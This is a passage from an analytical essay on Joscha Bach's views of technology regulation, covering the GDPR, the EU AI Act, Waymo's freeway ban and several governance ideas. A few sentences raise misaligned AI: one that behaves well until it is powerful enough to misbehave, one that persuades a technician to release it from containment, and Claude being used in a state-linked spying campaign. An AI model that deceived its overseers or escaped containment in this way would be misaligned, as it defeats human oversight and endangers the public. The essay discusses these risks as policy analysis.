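He has partly blamed the wrong law. The duty to ask before storing cookies comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which the EU tightened in 2009. The GDPR made matters worse by setting a stricter standard of consent, so sites could no longer rely on pre-ticked boxes. Equifax is also a poor example, because its major breach happened in 2017, before the GDPR applied. Britain's data regulator could fine Equifax's British arm only £500,000, the maximum under the old law. The same regulator fined British Airways £20 million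 for a breach in 2018, when the GDPR was in force.

In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson describes the invisible benefits that Bach doubted. The GDPR lets people correct false data about themselves and ask for a review of fully automated decisions. She compares personal data to airspace, which a country must defend once others have the technology to enter it. Some big technology firms threatened to leave the EU over the law, but in the end most of them roughly complied because they wanted EU customers.

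Even so, the GDPR did harm that Bach could have cited instead of the banners. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new launches fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers and that Google's share of the remaining business grew. Some of the lost apps may not have been worth keeping. But these findings are good evidence for Bach's view that costly rules favour incumbents, and much better evidence than anything he told Trazzi.

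The banners also support his complaint that nobody is held responsible for a bad law. The Commission proposed a replacement for the ePrivacy Directive in 2017 and abandoned it in 2025 after failing to get it passed. Later that year it proposed new rules to cut the number of banners. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* suggests that the EU keeps legislating because its budget is only about 1% of its members' income, so officials who want to achieve something have to do it by making rules. This explains why they write many laws, but not why the laws would be bad.

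### Emotions, faces and the AI Act

When Bach spoke to Trazzi, the EU AI Act was still a draft. Parliament had adopted its version in June 2023 and was about to negotiate with the Commission and the member states, according to Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023). Bach said part of the Act would forbid using AI to model emotions. He thought such a ban would sound insane if applied to people, and he wanted AI that could help psychologists and monitor his own mental states.

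Even Parliament's draft was narrower than that, banning emotion recognition only in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final law, adopted in 2024, bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Both of the uses Bach wanted remain legal, so his fear of a ban was wrong. But the Act classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and risk management. These may make both uses expensive to offer, and a small company building a mood tracker could have reason to complain.

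Bach also objected to people who insist that police face recognition must be bad, when "it depends on the context". Parliament's draft would have completely banned live recognition in public places, as he feared. The final Act lets police use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. This is much closer to Bach's position, though civil liberties groups think the exceptions encourage mass surveillance.

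### Would the Act ruin 80% of AI research?

Trazzi recalled Bach saying in the debate with Leahy that European rules would ruin 80% of AI research. The summary and quotations that Machine Learning Street Talk published with the debate don't include this figure, so it rests on Trazzi's memory. Bach didn't correct or defend it, and talked about the GDPR instead.

The Act's text does not support such a number. It exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hovy (2023), in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, expected extra paperwork to make Europe less attractive to researchers, but thought better documentation would also make their work more thorough. A company may still drop a research project if it expects trouble selling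 the result, and the research exemption can't prevent that. But the figure would be right only if this happened to most AI research.

Researchers had more reason to worry about open models in 2023. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* explains that the draft's open-source exemption left out foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, warned in its *Open letter to EU Parliament* that deterring open-source AI would harm Europe's security and competitiveness. The final Act frees the developers of most open general-purpose models from some documentation duties. They must still publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

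This gives companies a reason to call a model open when it isn't. The Open Source Initiative reminded the Commission in *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025) that the exemption is for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share. Meta has called its Llama models open source, although the licence requires the largest competing platforms to ask Meta for permission to use them. If regulators accepted such labels, an exemption meant for small developers would help an incumbent.

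### The case for the Act, and its delay

Bryson advised on the Act from its early stages and calls it "rock-solid" legislation in *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025). She defends EU digital law more broadly by arguing that a government has a duty to protect people's rights, whether or not the companies concerned are European. Regulators cannot inspect every line of code, so the law makes companies assess their own risks and lets officials check the work. Unlike Bach, she blames the power of incumbents on the US relaxing its antitrust rules from the late 1970s, which let technology companies grow until they could shut out competitors. Bach rarely considers that a market can produce entrenched incumbents without help from a regulator.

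Bach's deeper disagreement with the Act is about timing. He told Trazzi that nobody can judge most uses of AI before they exist, and that good internet laws came after something had gone wrong. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, and doubt whether it will stay up to date. The Act's history gives some support to both Bach's view and the proactive approach. Lawmakers failed to foresee the most important development in the field, general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for these models, but lawmakers added some before the law took effect.

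Companies fought those additions. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, which Marcus called corporate capture in *Crisis point in AI?*. One of the main lobbyists was Mistral, a French start-up founded that year, whose advisers included a former French digital minister. It seems that newcomers can also capture governments that hope to turn them into national champions.

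The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules, which make up much of the law, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "Omnibus" package, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* treats the Omnibus itself as capture, because lawmakers rely so heavily on large technology companies for expertise. Start-ups also wanted relief, so the delay alone doesn't show whose interests prevailed.

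## The regulation he would accept

Bach told The Inside View in 2023 that "a lot of AI regulation could be beneficial", though he didn't see how anyone could enact good rules at the time. He endorsed five kinds of governance during the interview, mostly in passing and never as a programme. Some of them conflict.

### Waiting until something goes wrong

Bach would let people use a technology first and write rules once they can point to actual problems. He takes cars and the Internet as his models. Laws on pirated software and child pornography online all came, he says, in response to things that had gone wrong. They did not end these crimes, but they kept software companies in business and let police prosecute offenders. (Copyright and the bans on child pornography were in fact older than the web, so the early Internet had more law than he suggests.)

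Bach thinks a society builds most of what matters before the rules are in place. In an undated podcast for Intel, recorded while he worked there, he said nobody could get the permits to build Manhattan today. He expected AI's "wild west phase" to end in costly certification, and thought that within a few years even a new podcast might need a certificate. He was predicting this rather than recommending it, and it hasn't happened.

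The history of cars supports him less than he thinks. The United States passed its first major federal car-safety law in 1966, about fifteen years after its millionth traffic death. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by roughly three-quarters. Learning from experience worked, but legislators took a long time to act on what they had learned.

Bach thought that deepfakes, which are realistic AI forgeries, had not yet changed an election. In January 2024, some months after he said this, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covered AI voices. Regulators rarely react faster than that, and the commission could act so quickly only because the law already existed.

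By the 2026 midterms, AI was common in American campaigns. Some ads used it only to replace stock footage, but one made a Texas Senate candidate appear to deliver an invented monologue.

None of this shows that AI changed an election result. The ads show what campaigns tried, but not how many voters they persuaded. Experiments could estimate how far such ads move the average voter, but could hardly establish that a particular forgery decided a close race. Bach's method depends on people recognising harms afterwards, and they might not recognise a stolen election.

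### Waymo's freeways

When Trazzi asked whether society should just wait for bad things to happen with AI, Bach changed the subject to self-driving cars. He thinks people fear them too much, and that a shared fleet would free the land now used for parking and provide automated door-to-door public transport. In 2023 he suspected that such cars would have to be AGI "in some sense", or at least smarter than horses, to be reliable enough.

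Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has done well without AGI. The company's own analyses found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in 2026 several of them entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. California barred its cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

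This looks like a success for Bach's approach, because the state responded to something that had happened, before anyone was injured, and restricted only the part of the service that had failed. But California could act so quickly because it already required driverless-car companies to hold permits, a form of advance permission that Bach distrusts. If the state had waited for an accident before requiring permits, it would have had none to suspend.

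### When the first harm is the last

The main objection to waiting for harm is that some harms leave nobody in a position to learn from them. Suppose a technology would cause n accidents, each doing harm L, and legislators act after the first k with a rule that prevents a share e of the rest. The rule then prevents this much harm:

e · (n − k) · L

With cars, n is in the millions, so even a slow legislature can prevent most of the harm. If the first serious AI accident destroys civilisation, n and k are both 1, and even a perfect rule would prevent none of the harm.

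Bach could reply that smaller accidents will come first. He told Digital Disruption in June 2026 that AI was "a lot safer" than he had expected, and that people could watch it slowly improve and could react. This is a reasonable answer for chatbots that give bad advice, because their failures are frequent and visible. It works less well for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, because its good record would give people false confidence.

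### Small experiments on conscious AI

Bach doesn't apply his wait-and-see rule to everything. He told Trazzi that AI research should "definitely have safety protocols similar as we have in biotech". In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, although nobody had been hurt. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on how to contain the work, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Genetic engineering then flourished. This history is probably a fair answer to Bach's question about whether delaying something ever made it better.

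He wants such protocols for research into conscious AI. He considers this the most important safety research and thinks hardly anyone is doing it. In *Lex Fridman Podcast #392* (2023), he proposed building a small system from scratch, perhaps at the level of a cat and with limited resources, instead of starting with a language model. Researchers could then study how the system comes to notice itself. He told Trazzi it would not be a good idea to "wake up the internet" and hope for the best.

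Biological laboratories work at graded levels of containment, with stricter rules for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic adopted a version of this system for its AI models in September 2023, shortly after Bach's interview. But a clever AI, unlike a virus, might persuade a technician to let it out. Bach seems to know this, because in answering Trazzi he recalled William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a police force keeps AIs below a certain level and one of them gets free by hiring people to help it.

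It is also uncertain how much a cat-sized experiment would reveal. Bach says that cats cooperate with people partly because they would otherwise have to find their own food. An AI that could look after itself would lack that reason. Small experiments could still show, at little risk, whether his idea of machine consciousness works at all.

He did not say who would enforce the protocols. The American guidelines on gene-splicing bind institutions that take federal research money, but most frontier AI research happens in private companies.

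### The bank's chatbot

Bach's third kind of governance is use-case regulation, which sets rules for a particular application instead of for AI in general. He described a chatbot that advises a bank's customers. It should stick to the point and take account of where it is being used. The bank should probably run it on its own computers, so that the safety of customers' details does not depend on OpenAI's security. The chatbot doesn't need to be trained on the plots of films about bank robberies or on a lot of writing against banks. Bach suggested using a large model to generate training material for a smaller one that has only the knowledge the job requires.

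Much of the law already works this way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and applied the ordinary rule that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers, which required no theory of AI.

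But a bank cannot repair a fault in a model it rents, and many other businesses may be renting the same model. It would be more efficient to require the developer to find the fault once. Use-case rules also don't cover a model that does damage in its developer's laboratory before anyone has sold it. Bach's laboratory protocols might cover that case if they were binding on private companies.

### Adults only

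Bach thought that language models as they existed in 2023 should "probably be R-rated". He argued that adults should be as free to use a chatbot as they are to read any book in the library, but that a model in a school should suit the school. He told Fridman that a language model doesn't identify its user, so it may give a child a traumatic answer.

Later events support the distinction. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. The next month OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted version. But age is a crude guide to who is vulnerable. That October the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them must have been adults.

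In 2026 Bach seemed to want competence to count as well as age. He asked why someone with a university degree who roughly understands how a medicine works should need a doctor's permission to order it. He wants AI that can tell him which medicines work, partly to check on his doctor.

However, a film rating protects the viewer, while the worst misuse of AI harms other people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks. An age check would do little to stop such attackers.

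In 2023 Bach said that a chatbot's account of how to make a pathogen was worse than the published papers. The British agency's warning about hacking partly fits this view, because the agency expected AI mainly to improve techniques that attackers already used. But the spying campaign shows that an AI agent can supply labour as well as the knowledge found in papers, and Bach had said that the need for dedication and practice held people back.

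In biology, AI had beaten virologists on practical laboratory questions by 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. This is weaker than evidence of an attack, but it makes Bach's 2023 answer out of date.

### Open source, with an exception

An R rating would be nearly impossible to enforce on a model that anyone can download, and Bach wants such models to exist. He told Fridman that open source must never die, because people need systems they control that can compete with those of corporations. He was especially worried about rules that would stop "a small group of kids" from building their own language model. But he does not want to make open source compulsory. He said that the Linux desktop is still ugly and that large designs often need central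 direction.

Meta's release of its language models did not worry him much in 2023, because he thought language models were "not very dangerous yet". That view was easy to reconcile with his exception for pathogens when no model contained much information about them. His reasons suggest that the exception would also apply to an open model that could help a beginner make a pathogen, since publishing the model would be much like publishing the research. He has not drawn this conclusion himself.

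Open models also weaken the case for waiting until harm appears, because a company can withdraw a chatbot that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. Bach's preference for openness can still be right for most models, since openness also helps defenders and researchers, but the check for dangerous abilities has to come before release.

### Laws that must prove their worth

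Trazzi asked Bach which AI regulation he would pass as president of the United States. Bach chose a rule about lawmaking in general, and joked that this showed he wasn't suited to the job. Every change in the law would have to come with a prediction of the good it would do and a way to measure whether it had done so. If the law missed its target after six months, two years or five years, it would lapse automatically. Legislators who had passed it "against better knowledge" might face consequences. If nobody could name a measure, Bach thought it was perhaps too early to legislate.

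Existing sunset clauses are milder, since they usually make a law lapse unless legislators renew it. Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire this way in 2004. Christopher Koper, who had evaluated the ban for the Justice Department's research agency, wrote that if Congress renewed it, its effect on gun violence might be too small to measure reliably.

For rare disasters, measurement is much harder still. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a law halves this to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the law saves 5,000 lives a year on average, which is far more than most laws do. But this is what the record would probably look like:

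| | Yearly risk | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 1% | 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% |
| With the law | 0.5% | 0.995⁵ ≈ 97.5% |

Someone who thought the law had a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 50.6% after five years without a catastrophe. It would take nearly 600 such years for the evidence to favour the law by 20 to 1. If Congress set the target as "no catastrophe within five years", a useless law would meet it about 95% of the time. If Congress instead required proof that catastrophes had become rarer, even an excellent law would fail, because there would almost certainly have been none to begin with.

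Intermediate measures are more promising. Suppose AI companies have 40 serious near misses a year and the law halves those too. A drop from 40 to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, and people could see it within a year or two. The incident reports that California now requires could supply such figures, although a new duty to report will raise the count at first. Legislators could use the first year as a baseline, or set a target for how many of the faults found by outside auditors must be fixed within 90 days.

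Bach asked only for "any kind of hard measure", so a law with a target like this would probably meet his test. But near misses may not resemble catastrophes closely enough to predict them. A law can also meet its target without achieving its purpose. A cookie law that promised to put consent notices on 90% of websites would easily have met its target by producing the banners Bach hates.

Another problem with his idea of punishing legislators is that they would risk something by passing a law and nothing by failing to pass one, the reverse of the bias he sees in ethics committees. A fairer version would also hold them accountable for ignoring predictable disasters. Singapore, which he praised in 2026 for tying officials' pay to the economy's performance, comes closer to this, because an official there can lose money by doing nothing. Bach doubted that a country as large as the US could copy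 it.

### Competing regulators

Bach's most recent proposals, from the same 2026 interview, are mostly about medicine and housing. He would let each American state run its own version of the Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for medicines that other countries have approved or that would do little harm if misused. He would also create "innovation zones" where communities write their own building codes. He accepts that this could mean more accidents.

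Competition of this kind would make his measurable-target rule easier to apply. Bach complained in the interview that nobody can test theories about why institutions decline, because "there's no control group". If ten states adopted a rule and forty did not, the forty would serve as a control group. This approach suits medicines and houses, whose risks fall mainly on their users, much better than dangerous AI, because a state that allowed reckless AI development would put the other forty-nine at risk too.

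He also defended licensing in finance. He said banks need licences because a licence lets its holder game the monetary system, and the public is safer when few people can do that. He worries that cryptocurrency has escaped this control. His argument seems to apply to any technology that a few private companies could use to endanger a system everyone depends on. Bach did not extend it to AI, and he would presumably answer that bank regulators at least know what a failing bank looks like.

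### Speed limits and the AI race

Bach made his best argument for regulation while explaining the prisoner's dilemma to Trazzi. Every driver wants to go as fast as possible, he said, but if everyone does, crashes block the road and nobody gets anywhere. So drivers pay taxes for police who will fine them, and on average they all arrive sooner.

People who want to govern AI development usually make the same argument about laboratories. In this example, with invented scores, each laboratory can be careful or race:

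| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each gain a point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. If a regulator takes 2 points from anyone who races, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Bach accepts this reasoning for highway traffic, so he needs a reason to reject it for AI.

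He would probably answer that no such regulator exists between states, though this is an inference from his other remarks. He told Fridman that stopping AI would be as hard to coordinate as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. A country that fined its own laboratories would then be restraining itself voluntarily, with nothing to make other countries do the same.

Bach also told Trazzi that players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely can cooperate without a regulator, because each can punish the other's betrayal in the next round. But he noted that in a finite game a player may gain by betraying the other in the last round, and he had said earlier that whoever lacked AGI would expect the other side to control the world. If that is right, the race to AGI may be a last round. Repetition would then not help, which would leave only his other solution, a regulator or something that does a regulator's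 job.

Even without a world government, Washington could police the race among American laboratories, though the country would lose some of its lead over China. Treaties can also sometimes restrain states without a police force to enforce them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. AGI would be harder to give up because it has no substitute, whereas manufacturers soon had substitutes for those chemicals.
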